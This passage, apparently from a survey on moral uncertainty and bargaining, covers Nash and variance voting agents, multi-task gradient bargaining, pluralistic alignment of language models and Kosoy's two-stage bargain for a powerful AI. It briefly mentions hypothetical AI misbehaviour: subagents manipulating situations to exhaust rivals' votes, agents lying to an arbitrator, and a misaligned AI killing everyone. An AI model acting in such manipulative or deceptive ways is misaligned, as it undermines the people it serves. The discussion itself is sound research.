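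The table gives each policy's expected gains, with the demanding subagent's first. One column uses Alice's even odds. In the other, each subagent thinks the book is 75% likely to favour its own theory.

| Policy | Gift if credence rises to 75% | Gift if credence falls to 25% | Gains at even odds | Gains if each subagent expects support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original weights | £13.33 | £13.33 | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.667, 0.577) |
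| Bargain afresh | £17.14 | £8.00 | (0.629, 0.576) | (0.743, 0.675) |
| Bet in advance | £19.52 | £0 | (0.488, 0.577) | (0.732, 0.789) |

At even odds, bargaining afresh is worse for both subagents than keeping the original weights, though the lenient subagent loses very little. Both lose because the frontier is curved, so moving back and forth along it gives a worse average than staying in one place. Gustafsson found the same kind of defect in "my favourite theory".

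If the subagents share Alice's odds, they will agree in advance that she should ignore the book. This result is hard to defend, because the rule is meant to let her credences guide her.

Lloyd made each subagent certain that the infallible oracle would endorse its theory, but here each subagent only needs to reason as if its own theory were true. By Bayes' theorem, a book that moves Alice from 50% to either 75% or 25%, with equal probability, has a 75% chance of favouring whichever theory is true. Each subagent then expects the book to support its theory, as in the last column, so Critch's result applies. The Nash rule selects the bet, under which Alice gives £19.52 if the book supports the demanding theory and nothing if it doesn't.

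The bet makes Alice responsive to moral arguments, but it also makes her choices similar to those she would make under MEC. If she compared the two scales without adjusting them, she would give either £19.44 or nothing under MEC. She also loses some of the moderation that attracts people to bargaining, since she may give nothing to a theory in which she still has 25% credence.

She may then be tempted to bargain again, because a new bargain would have her give £8. Critch and Russell warn that such agreements help only if the parties are willing to uphold them once their implicit bets are settled. Unlike countries, subagents can't withdraw from an agreement, but Alice can restart the bargaining whenever she likes. If the subagents expect her to do so, they can't rely on the bet.

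However, a promise never to restart would be too strict, because neither fixed weights nor bets allow for a theory that Alice had not heard of when she made the bargain. The theory had no subagent, so its weight is zero, and no observation can raise it because zero times any probability is still zero. Alice has to bargain again to take the new theory into account.

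## Learning systems that balance several theories or tasks

Alice can work out a bargain with pen and paper because she has few options, but a robot takes thousands of small steps and has too many options to list. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman describe the first agent that learned to act under several moral theories at once. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time.

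A reinforcement learning agent normally has one source of reward. In Ecoffet and Lehman's work, each theory supplies its own reward, which is the choiceworthiness it assigns to each action in each situation. If the theories share a scale, the agent can learn to maximise the credence-weighted sum of these rewards, which is maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). But when Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied all of a rule-based theory's choiceworthiness values by ten, the MEC agent behaved differently. They therefore wanted a method that gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its scale.

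### A voting budget for each theory

In their first method, each theory has a subagent, which is a small neural network. All the subagents get the same voting budget for each episode (one complete run of the task). At each step, they vote for or against the available actions, in any amount their remaining budgets allow. The agent multiplies each subagent's votes by the credence in its theory, takes the action with the highest total, and deducts the votes from the budgets. A subagent that uses up its budget early cannot influence later actions in that episode.

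Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budgets so that the outcome doesn't depend on how theories are counted. Suppose that a vote of size v costs v², and that the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rule-based theory. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, the subagents can cast votes of 0.77 and 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer then splits the rule-based theory into two variants that agree about this choice, each has a budget of 0.2 and can cast a vote of 0.45. Their combined vote of 0.89 beats utilitarianism's 0.77. With equal budgets and votes weighted by credence, the split would not change the outcome.

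The subagents learn how to vote by playing against each other, each trained to maximize choiceworthiness under its own theory. The training aims at a Nash equilibrium, where no subagent could do better by changing only its own votes. The method is called Nash voting after this equilibrium, but it doesn't use the Nash bargaining solution. The subagents don't make deals, and the agent doesn't multiply their gains. There is no disagreement point, because the action with the most votes wins however much the subagents disagree.

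The second method, variance voting, takes away the subagents' freedom to vote tactically. The vote of theory i for action a in situation s is

pᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here pᵢ is the credence in the theory, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness expected under the theory if the agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as it usually does. The average of these values over the available actions is μᵢ(s). The divisor σᵢ is the square root of their variance, averaged over the situations the agent meets, and measures how much the values typically differ between actions. Variance voting is a version of MEC that sets the exchange rate between theories statistically.

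### The trolley on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grids where a runaway trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, with X between 1 and 10. The agent can walk to a switch and divert the trolley towards a single bystander. Diverting scores −1 under both theories. Doing nothing scores −X under the utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and 0 under the rule-based theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes.

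When an episode contained a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won under Nash voting, whether there were two people on the track or ten. The subagents had no other use for their voting budgets, so they used all their votes every time. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the agent did not know how many people the second would involve, the subagents learned to save votes if the first problem was minor, so the choice depended somewhat on the stakes.

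Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even in a single problem, but only because σᵢ is an average over many problems. Rescaling the theories separately for each choice would have hidden the stakes, as it did for Jenny.

A simplified calculation, with one vote on the outcome instead of many votes on moves, shows how the averaging works. When X varies evenly from 1 to 10, σ is 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for the rule-based theory. The agent then needs at least 37% credence in utilitarianism to save ten people and at least 84% to save two. If the designers had trained it on emergencies with up to 100 people, σ for utilitarianism would be 28.6, and saving ten people would require at least 86% credence. The value of ten lives in the vote therefore depends on which emergencies the designers included in training.

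A harder version tested whether the agent could compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| Option | Utilitarian theory | Rule-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but it is tolerable to both when several people are on the track. Nash voting essentially never chose it. If utilitarianism has 60% credence, its subagent can spend its whole voting budget on pushing, and the other subagent's 40% is too little to stop it, so the stronger subagent has no reason to compromise. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the subagents without information about which theory they were facing, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley, so the lack of compromise came partly from the subagents' ability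 to predict their opponents.

Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were close. In the same kind of simplified calculation with five people on the track, it diverts for any credence in utilitarianism between about 31% and 80%. The weighted Nash bargaining solution, starting from the anti-utopia point (−5, −4), diverts over a similar range, from 25% to 75%.

### An option nobody wants

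Variance voting fails in a different case. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple trolley problem, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the rule-based one. Neither theory recommends this action, yet adding it changed many of the agent's choices from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In the simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to save ten people rises from 37% to 78%. The doomsday action widens the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and ten almost disappears. Nash voting was unaffected, since subagents don't need to use votes against an option that none of them supports.

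Abdullah's rat experiments caused the same problem for the Nash bargaining solution, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt responded by ignoring options that are not on the Pareto frontier. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that such remedies fail if the agent has even slight credence in a third theory that favours doomsday. Every theory would then no longer reject doomsday, and it would be on the Pareto frontier, so the remedy for the bargaining solution would fail too.

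They also considered having the agent pick a theory at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and follow it. An agent might have 0.1% credence in a theory that rejects all technology, and following that theory would mean shutting down the internet permanently. If the agent draws again at every step, it has a 63% chance of drawing this theory within 1,000 steps. Drawing only once, before the agent starts work, would reduce the risk, but different teams may release many agents that each make their own draw. The weighted Nash bargaining solution also selects lotteries when two theories disagree about two options, so an AI that applied it at every step would run a similar risk.

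### Predicting the compromise

In another version, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. The utilitarian theory gives the lie itself no weight. The rule-based theory counts it as wrong, though much less wrong than pushing. Lying and then not pushing makes no sense under either theory, but an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard technique, often did that.

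Q-learning values an action as if the best possible action will follow it. The utilitarian subagent expected to push the man next, so it voted strongly for the lie, and then it lost the second vote. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by having each subagent learn from what the whole agent actually did next. The subagents then behave like the couple who choose a city by predicting their own later choices. This prevents the useless lie but does not let them commit to a joint plan.

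Training the subagents against each other was often unstable under Nash voting. While one learns, its opponent's behaviour keeps changing, so a vote that worked earlier may stop working. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a general obstacle in reinforcement learning and cites impossibility results on reaching a Nash equilibrium when learners adjust independently. When the grid contained two of the harder trolley problems in a row, Nash voting never settled, and it is unclear whether an equilibrium exists there. Variance voting was much steadier, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a small problem in which it alternates between two policies forever, because adopting either one changes the variances in favour of the other.

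They also warned, without testing it, that under Nash voting a subagent might steer the agent into situations where a rival theory has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its votes. Bostrom had wanted to ban blackmail from his moral parliament but could not define it, and a similar tactic could emerge from training without anyone intending it.

All these results come from tiny grids with two theories whose scores the designers wrote by hand. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each experiment once, and where training was unstable, they showed the outcome they judged closest to equilibrium. The designers also set the credences, but the agent trains under many different credences, so it can accept new ones without retraining. *Accounting for Context* examines how credences might vary with the situation.

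### Tasks that bargain over every update

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) uses the Nash bargaining solution with tasks, rather than moral theories, as the parties. A single neural network may have to do several things, such as recognising the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. Training changes the network's parameters in many small updates, and an update that helps one task can harm another.

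For each task i, let gᵢ be the direction of change that reduces the task's error fastest, with a length equal to the rate of reduction. An update Δ then improves task i by about gᵢ · Δ, the product of the two vectors. The tasks bargain over all updates up to a fixed length. If they fail to agree, the network stays as it is, which is worth 0 to every task. The Nash solution is the update that maximises

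log(g₁ · Δ) + log(g₂ · Δ) + … + log(gₖ · Δ).

A longer step in a good direction helps every task, so the solution uses the full length allowed. At the best direction, turning slightly either way must bring no improvement, which means that the slope of the sum points along Δ itself. The slope is the sum of the vectors gᵢ, each divided by gᵢ · Δ. Apart from its length, the update is therefore a weighted sum of the gᵢ, and each weight αᵢ is 1/(gᵢ · Δ). If G is the matrix with the gᵢ as its columns, the weights satisfy

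GᵀGα = 1/α,

where 1/α contains the reciprocal of each weight. These are the weights that let Alice carry out her bargain by maximising a sum, credence divided by gain, except that all tasks count equally and the network recalculates the weights as it trains.

Suppose g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Adding them gives the update Δ = (9.4, 0.8), which helps the first task but makes the second worse, because g₂ · Δ = −5. The Nash weights, about 0.16 and 1.58, give an update in the direction (0.4, 0.8). Each task then improves at about 45% of the fastest rate it could achieve alone. With two equally important tasks, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same update, because the tasks are symmetric once their scales are removed. The two rules can differ only when there are three or more tasks or when the tasks are not equally important.

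Navon and colleagues compared their method with many others on four benchmarks. The first three rows give the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, and the last gives the success rate.

| Benchmark | Nash solution | Best rival method | All tasks trained together without balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 properties of molecules | 62% worse | 77% worse | 178% worse |
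| 3 tasks on indoor photographs | 4.0% better | 0.8% better | 5.6% worse |
| 2 tasks on street photographs | 6.8% worse | 5.9% worse | 22.6% worse |
| 10 tasks for a simulated robot | 91% success | 84% success | 49% success |

Separate networks for the ten robot tasks succeeded 90% of the time, so sharing one network did not reduce success there. Scale invariance seems to explain much of bargaining's advantage. On the molecules, a method that only adds the logarithms of the errors, which removes the effect of their scales without any bargaining, came within a point of the best rival. Bargaining at every update is slow, taking 41 seconds per robot episode compared with 7 for plain training. Recalculating the weights only once every 100 updates cut the time to 8 seconds and still gave 87% success.

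### Why "no update" works

Choosing a disagreement point caused most of the trouble in Abdullah's and Heiyau's cases, but it is easy here because the parameters actually stay where they are if bargaining produces no update. Training also starts with a network that performs badly on every task, so at first there is room to improve on all of them.

Using "do nothing" as the disagreement point gave some moral theories a veto, and using "no update" can do the same for tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* that positive weights exist exactly when some small update would help every task. If one task is already as good as it can be, no such update exists and the method stops. A choice between killing one person and letting two die starts in this position, because no change in the decision helps both theories. Bargaining over updates can bring a network to the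 Pareto frontier, but it gives no reason to move from one point on the frontier to another.

Each update is a separate bargain, so the point at which training stops depends on where the network started and the path it took. This is another instance of the problem of small worlds. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses two phases of training. The first finds a competitive equilibrium between the tasks, and the second maximises the product of their improvements over that equilibrium. The disagreement point therefore stays fixed throughout the second phase, but the final result depends on how the tasks competed in the first.

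Zhao also lets the tasks have unequal weights, which could represent credences. Two tasks with weights of 90% and 10% and perpendicular directions of improvement would improve at 95% and 32% of their fastest possible rates. In *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023), the system learns each task's weight from how much it helps a main task. An agent unsure between moral theories could not set its weights this way, because it has no main theory.

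Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Nash solution can change when a score is replaced with its logarithm. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) criticizes it for this and proposes a rule that gives the same answer after any change that preserves the order of the scores. The objection applies to bargaining over final results. But over a tiny update, taking the logarithm of a task's error only multiplies gᵢ by a positive number, so the direction of a step-by-step Nash update stays the same. Bargaining in small steps may therefore suit moral theories that rank outcomes without measuring the distances between them, if the agent's options vary smoothly enough to allow small steps.

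### Planning with ranked theories

Researchers who kept moral theories as the parties have mostly moved away from bargaining. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) replaces credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties. Its planner is given the probabilities of all outcomes and searches for a policy that the agent could defend whatever the outcome. An outcome counts against a policy if a different policy could have avoided a moral violation and the agent could have foreseen this. The planner picks the policy with the lowest probability of such an outcome.

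Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. New supplies are two hours away. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 16%. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 30% chance that exactly one of them dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death is valued at −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has an expected value of −8.4.

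Suppose the planner gives equal rank to a theory that counts deaths and one that forbids stealing. Every outcome of stealing breaks a rule that Hal could have kept, so stealing has a 100% probability of a regrettable outcome. Waiting is regrettable only if Hal dies, and the probability of that is 84%, so the planner selects waiting. If the theory that counts deaths ranks strictly higher, the planner selects stealing.

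The planner does not have to measure theft and death on a common scale. It also never chooses at random, because Kolker and colleagues doubt that randomness is acceptable in ethical decisions. But a ranking of theories cannot express 60% credence in one and 40% in another. When the theories are tied, Hal should wait rather than steal Carla's insulin, even if she has plenty, as long as waiting leaves him some chance of survival.

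Other work keeps credences and a common scale but changes how the agent averages. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. There is a 50% chance that four people are in the room on the left. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory with an absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger.

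| Room | Utilitarian theory (99%) | Duty theory (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has 1% credence. Under the credence-weighted median it goes left, and under the weighted Nash bargaining solution, starting from the anti-utopia point, it goes left with 99% probability. Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism formally and prove that MEC is fanatical in the most extreme form and that the median is not fanatical at all. With only two theories, however, the median follows whichever has more than half the credence. If the split were 51% to 49%, the duty theory would still have no effect on the decision, as happens under Nash voting in the simple trolley problem.

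The firefighting robot is hypothetical, and Hal's dilemma has only six states. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) used more realistic inputs in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, training three language models on sentences about utilitarianism, duties and virtues. They combined the models' scores by MEC, with equal weights and equalised variance, and the combined judgements partly agreed with common-sense morality. But they could not find a representative set of actions for measuring variance, so they used only the options under comparison. An unwanted extra option could therefore distort the result, as the doomsday option did. The training data also had a basic flaw, because the utilitarian examples rated only the well-being of the person in the sentence and left out everyone else affected.

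### Conflicting preferences in language models

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's comparisons is itself a rule for combining their preferences, although nobody chose it as one. The survey adds that some proposals for making the rule explicit are not yet settled practice.

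Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, record which group made each comparison, learn a separate reward for each group, and combine the rewards by the Nash product, the sum or the smallest reward. In their example, half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The three answers tie in both the pooled comparisons and the sum of rewards. The Nash product is 0.25 for B and 0 for the others, so maximizing it selects B, the compromise.

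A language model can also vary its answers, which weakens the example. If it gave A half the time and C half the time, each group's expected reward would again be 0.5, so the product would match B's. James faced the same tie between splitting his donation and flipping a coin. The Nash product clearly favours the compromise only if both groups value it at more than 0.5, in which case the sum does too.

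Zhong and colleagues prove how much data their method needs, assuming the groups are known and answer honestly. Later research shows that groups may gain by misreporting their preferences under such rules. This problem arises only when the parties are people, because imagined subagents cannot lie to the agent that imagines them.

Experiments on language models have used products of scores for simpler conflicts. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a model on one score for the user's welfare and another for the model's own. It compares adding the scores with raising each to a power and multiplying the results, which has the form of the weighted Nash product with a disagreement point of zero. The product gave the highest combined welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks.

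*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared Navon and colleagues' bargaining method with eight other ways of training models to solve mathematical problems accurately, briefly and clearly. The results depended more on the model than on the method. With one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, bargaining made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, as did every other existing method except one under which the model learned nothing. With another, Qwen3-1.7B, bargaining improved all three qualities, but so did most of the other methods.

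The fall in accuracy is surprising, because a Nash update should never work against any objective. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) confirms this property. But the property holds only for small enough steps and exact directions of improvement, and language-model training must estimate those directions from samples of the model's answers. Errors in the estimates may explain the decline. If so, "no update" protects each objective less well in a real language model than in theory.

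Some methods, such as Nash voting and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), are named after the Nash equilibrium rather than the Nash bargaining solution. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* generates several answers and sets up a game in which two players each try to pick the one people will prefer. The model then picks an answer at random, using the probabilities from the game's Nash equilibrium. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses the bargaining solution to combine specialised parts of a network, which involves no conflict of values. No one appears to have trained a language model with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although *Beyond Predictions* uses it to choose among lending decisions.

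*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, warns that such systems behave very differently depending on which formula combines the preferences. The large experiments do little to show which formula would suit moral uncertainty, because they balance accuracy, brevity and clarity, which can often improve together. Systems that balance directly conflicting moral theories have been tested only on small grids and in short planning problems, and none of them used the Nash bargaining solution.

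## Bargaining over what AI should be aligned with

A single AI system may serve millions of people who disagree about what it should do. The bargaining formulas still apply if the parties are those people, or the moral views they hold. The weights then reflect how many people hold each view instead of how likely it is to be true. But unlike imagined subagents, people can misreport what they want, make threats and refuse to accept the result. Many would also claim a right to be heard even if their views are probably mistaken.

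### Looking for the truth or for a deal

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson 2023) begins with cases where the right response to disagreement is obvious. If two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, an AI planning their evening should treat their opinions as evidence. If they want different holidays, there is no fact to discover, and the AI should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement doesn't clearly belong with either case. Two people who disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity may both want to do the right thing, and one of them may be wrong about what that is.

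Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution. A moral solution applies a theory or a set of principles and largely ignores who believes what. An epistemic solution treats people's opinions as evidence about which moral view is true, and may then apply a rule such as maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). A compromise solution applies a fair procedure, such as a vote, to people's opinions.

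Bargaining can be a way to handle an AI's uncertainty or a compromise among people, depending on where its weights come from. Suppose 90% of a population holds a view that the AI has strong evidence against. That view gets 90% of the bargaining power if the weights are shares of the population, but little if they are the AI's credences.

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest because picking one theory is a gamble and principles that everyone accepts don't cover enough cases. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) is more hopeful about principles. He asks what free and equal people could reasonably agree on while keeping their different values. One method is to imagine them choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Robinson replies that people can also disagree about what anyone would choose in that position,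 and about why an imaginary choice should bind them.

Robinson finds that neither epistemic nor compromise solutions are better in general. Both can give everyone an equal say and would probably keep an AI from making extremely unpopular decisions. An AI could even combine them, for instance by using MEC to decide which voting procedure to follow. But its designers still have to choose some first rule without full agreement. She advises them to minimise moral risk, which depends on how likely a choice is to be morally wrong and how much would be lost if it were. Designers who choose bargaining take such risks when they pick the disagreement point and decide who counts as a party.

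### The compromise that an average misses

An AI's alignment target is whatever the AI is supposed to be aligned with. In *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, Lloyd (2024) considers two targets that take account of disagreement and argues for a third.

One proposed target for AI alignment is a moral parliament whose members represent the views of the people affected. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated version, in which an AI would simulate the parliament and obey its decisions. Another target is socially expected choiceworthiness, which applies the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) to a society's range of moral views. Lloyd objects that both can miss an attractive compromise, and proposes a target based on bargaining.

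For example, a hypothetical AI allocates scarce treatment in a hospital. Sixty per cent of residents want it to favour younger patients, who have more years to gain, and 40% want it to treat patients in the order they arrive. Under a compromise policy, the AI departs from the queue only when the difference in expected years gained is large.

| Policy | Value on the 60% view | Value on the 40% view | Weighted average |
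|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the young | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Order of arrival | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Compromise | 80 | 8 | 51.2 |

The compromise gives each side 80% of the most it could get. In a simple majority vote, the young, who make up 60%, can ignore the compromise, and the weighted average also favours them. The weighted Nash solution, with gains measured from (0, 0), selects the compromise.

The objection to parliaments applies mainly to those that decide by majority or whose members can't make binding deals. Under the proportional voting in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the two sides would expect 60 and 4 without a deal, so both would gain by agreeing on the compromise. A supporter of averaging could respond by rescaling both views to run from 0 to 1, and the compromise would then win by 0.8 to 0.6.

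Rescaling doesn't help the minority if the compromise is slightly worse. If it gives each side 58% of its best result, the rescaled average is 0.58, against 0.60 for favouring the young, so the minority gets nothing. The Nash solution still selects the compromise with 95% probability and favours the young otherwise. The majority's expected value falls from 1 to 0.60, and the minority's rises from 0 to 0.55. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight fairness should have against the total. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) studies which of these people prefer.

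The starting point of (0, 0) favours neither side, but real parties may have something to fall back on. Suppose two groups are negotiating over an AI service. Each values control of the whole service at 100, and smaller shares in proportion. If both would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives each group 50. If one group already has private services worth 40 to it, it needs the AI less but gets 70, while the other group gets 30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result.

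A voluntary agreement may have to favor a group with a good alternative, because that group can walk away. But already having a private doctor is a poor reason to get better treatment at a public hospital. Starting the bargaining from a lottery over whose view prevails would remove this advantage, but the well-off group might then prefer no deal to the one the AI selects.

### Removing preferences about other people's lives

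In a 2021 online discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a more ambitious bargain for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. The parties are all the people alive when the AI starts operating, whom Kosoy calls its users, and the disagreement point is that everyone dies. Kosoy chose this point on the assumption that a misaligned AI would kill everyone if people failed to build an aligned one.

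In the first version, the AI would strike one bargain over the users' utility functions, so nobody would get an outcome they considered worse than everyone's death. But Kosoy saw that this might not protect someone whom millions of people wanted to harm. Nash's formula multiplies everyone's gains together, so the gains of the many people who would enjoy the harm can outweigh the victim's loss.

Suppose Nadia can live as she likes or under rules her neighbours prefer. The neighbours have good lives either way, but each dislikes her freedom.

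| Outcome | Value to Nadia | Value to each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 |
| Nadia lives freely | 10 | 6 |
| Nadia lives under the rules | 2 | 10 |

With one neighbour, the Nash solution lets Nadia live freely, but with ten or more it is certain to put her under the rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Kosoy thought better here, gives her a two-thirds chance of freedom however many neighbours there are.

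Kosoy's later version has two stages. The AI first modifies each utility function to remove preferences about other people's experiences. If xᵢ stands for user i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and y for everything that nobody experiences directly, the modified function is

vᵢ(xᵢ, y) = the largest value of uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) over all possible x₋ᵢ.

The AI scores each future for a user as if everyone else's experiences were what that user would want. So a neighbour's modified score is 10 whether or not Nadia is free, while Nadia's own score is still 10 if she is free and 2 if she isn't. The AI bargains using these modified scores, with everyone's death as the baseline. Nadia's freedom raises her score and lowers no one else's, so she gets it even if she has a million neighbours.

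In the second stage, the AI restores the original utility functions and bargains again, with the first result as the new disagreement point. Nadia now starts at 10 and each neighbour at 6, and no change can help the neighbours without harming her. The second stage recovers trades that the first one misses. For example, suppose Nadia and a neighbour each have a private habit that gives them 1 unit of utility, and each loses 3 because they find the other's habit repugnant. The first bargain lets both keep their habits. In the second, both give them up and each gains 2.

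The modification also reduces the danger of vetoes by people with extreme views. Some people might sincerely prefer extinction to any future in which someone suffers, and in a single bargain, one such person could veto every such future. Kosoy had considered excluding people with extreme views, but nobody in the discussion had a principled rule for deciding whom to exclude. The modified functions leave out concern about other people's suffering, which mostly removes this veto.

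The protection weakens the original guarantee. Suppose each neighbour hates Nadia's freedom so much that it is worth −5 to them instead of 6. A single bargain could not give her freedom for certain, because the neighbours would rather everyone died. The two-stage bargain still gives it to her, which leaves the neighbours with an outcome they consider worse than death. Many people would accept that result for intolerant neighbours, but the formula treats someone who can't bear the thought of other people being tortured in the same way. That person can object only in the second stage, when the torturer already has a disagreement point to defend.

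Another participant in the discussion found a gap in the modification. A user might want to experience another person's suffering in full detail, perhaps by having the AI create a copy of that person inside the user's own experiences. This wish concerns the user's own life, so the first stage does not remove it. Kosoy hoped that a theory still under development could define the boundary between people well enough to exclude such wishes.

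The same participants discussed whether the bargain would waste most of the future's potential value. Kosoy expected the result to be at least as good as a private utopia for each user, since most people care little about what happens far away. A utilitarian might consider this only slightly better than extinction, because the AI could have used the same resources to create vastly more happiness. Kosoy replied that very few people are utilitarians, and that the aim is a settlement almost everyone can accept. This did not reassure a critic who was unsure of their own values and might agree with the utilitarian after long reflection. For this critic, the AI would have to resolve moral uncertainty within each user before it could bargain between users.

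### Lying to the arbitrator

Both proposals require the AI to know what people want, and people may have reasons to mislead it. Nash's rule does protect against simple exaggeration, because it is scale-invariant.

People can still gain from other lies. When Alice divided her £20 under the unweighted Nash rule, the lenient subagent kept £6.67 because it valued the first pounds most. A real person in its place could keep £10 by claiming to value every pound equally.

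People can also lie about the disagreement point. Suppose two users are dividing resources worth 100 to each of them, and both value failure at 0. An honest bargain gives them 50 each. If one user convinces the AI that they value failure at 40, they get 70. But if both claim to value it at 60, no division can give each of them that much, because the claims add up to 120. The bargain then fails, even though both users would have preferred any division that gave them something.

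Kosoy suggested assigning each user an AI lawyer, which would learn the client's real preferences and report whatever served the client best. Clients would have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and skilled liars would have no advantage. A critic answered that the lawyers would still have a reason to lie to the arbitrator. Each would exaggerate until the risk of failure outweighed the likely gain, so some risk of everyone dying would remain. Kosoy agreed that the idea was unsatisfactory and offered others, such as learning people's values from records made before they had any reason to deceive the AI, though those records might not contain enough information.

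### Threats

A party can also improve its position by making failure to agree worse for everyone else. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to cover such threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no deal. These commitments determine the disagreement point, and the parties then agree on the Nash solution measured from it.

Suppose two countries can share 100 units of benefit from an AI, in any proportion. If talks fail and both stay peaceful, each gets 20, so the Nash solution gives them 50 each. The first country now commits to sabotaging the other's data centres if there is no deal. This would reduce its own fallback to 10 and the other's to −30. With disagreement values d₁ and d₂, its share of the deal is

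50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2,

which comes to 70. The threat gains the first country 20 units, although carrying it out would leave it worse off than peaceful failure.

The formula rewards a country for increasing the difference between the two fallbacks, even if this also hurts the country itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post on bargaining theory, argues that such disagreement points are suspicious. The threatening party hurts the other side only because it expects to split the gains from a deal afterwards, not because it likes this fallback or because the fallback is its best response to the other side. If an AI used this rule, governments would have a reason to develop ever more destructive weapons before the bargaining began.

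A fixed disagreement point removes that incentive. Under Kosoy's proposal, failure means that everyone dies, whatever anyone has threatened. But a government able to build its own AI may not believe that refusing would lead to extinction. If it expects to get 30% of its best outcome by acting alone, it has no reason to accept a deal that gives it 20%. Kosoy wanted an agreement good enough that nobody would start a war or an AI race to get something better. To achieve that, the AI would have to take account of the power each party actually has, including some power to do harm.

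The philosopher David Gauthier, in his work on morality as a bargain, proposed a middle course in which parties keep what they could get without a deal, except for gains from preying on or coercing others. In the example, the countries would bargain from (20, 20), and the AI would ignore the sabotage. This approach requires first deciding what counts as coercion. Bombing a data centre clearly does, but a country that refuses to sell computer chips could say it is only declining to help.

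### Who gets a seat

A being with no representative in the bargain gets only what the parties choose to give it. Suppose two people are dividing land. Both value every hectare equally, and neither cares about the animals living there. The Nash solution gives each person half and the animals nothing. If the designers add a representative for the animals, with the same weight and the same kind of utility function, each party gets a third. The most important decision for the animals is therefore whether to represent them, which the designers make before the bargaining begins.

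Kosoy limits representation to people who are alive when the AI starts operating. An AI can learn about them directly, and only they can agree to its launch or oppose it. Kosoy argues that future people have nothing to fear if present people want them treated well, since that wish is part of present people's utility functions. But this protects future people only as much as present people care about them. The protection may be weaker still in the two-stage version, because the first stage removes users' preferences about other users' experiences. It might also remove users' concern for beings who aren't users, depending on how the designers classify those beings' experiences.

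A critic raised a different worry about future people. Suppose 90% of users would let later generations join new rounds of bargaining, while 10% insist on keeping their share of power permanently. If each round gives a tenth of the remaining shared power to people who refuse to share it, those people will hold more than half of all power after seven rounds. Kosoy replied that there would be only one bargain, which would settle everything at the start. The 10% would keep their 10%, which Kosoy considered acceptable in exchange for their consent.

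If every affected being had an equal seat in the bargain, people would hold less than a billionth of the seats because there are so many insects. To avoid that, the designers would have to decide how much an insect's interests matter, which is one of the moral questions the bargain was supposed to settle.

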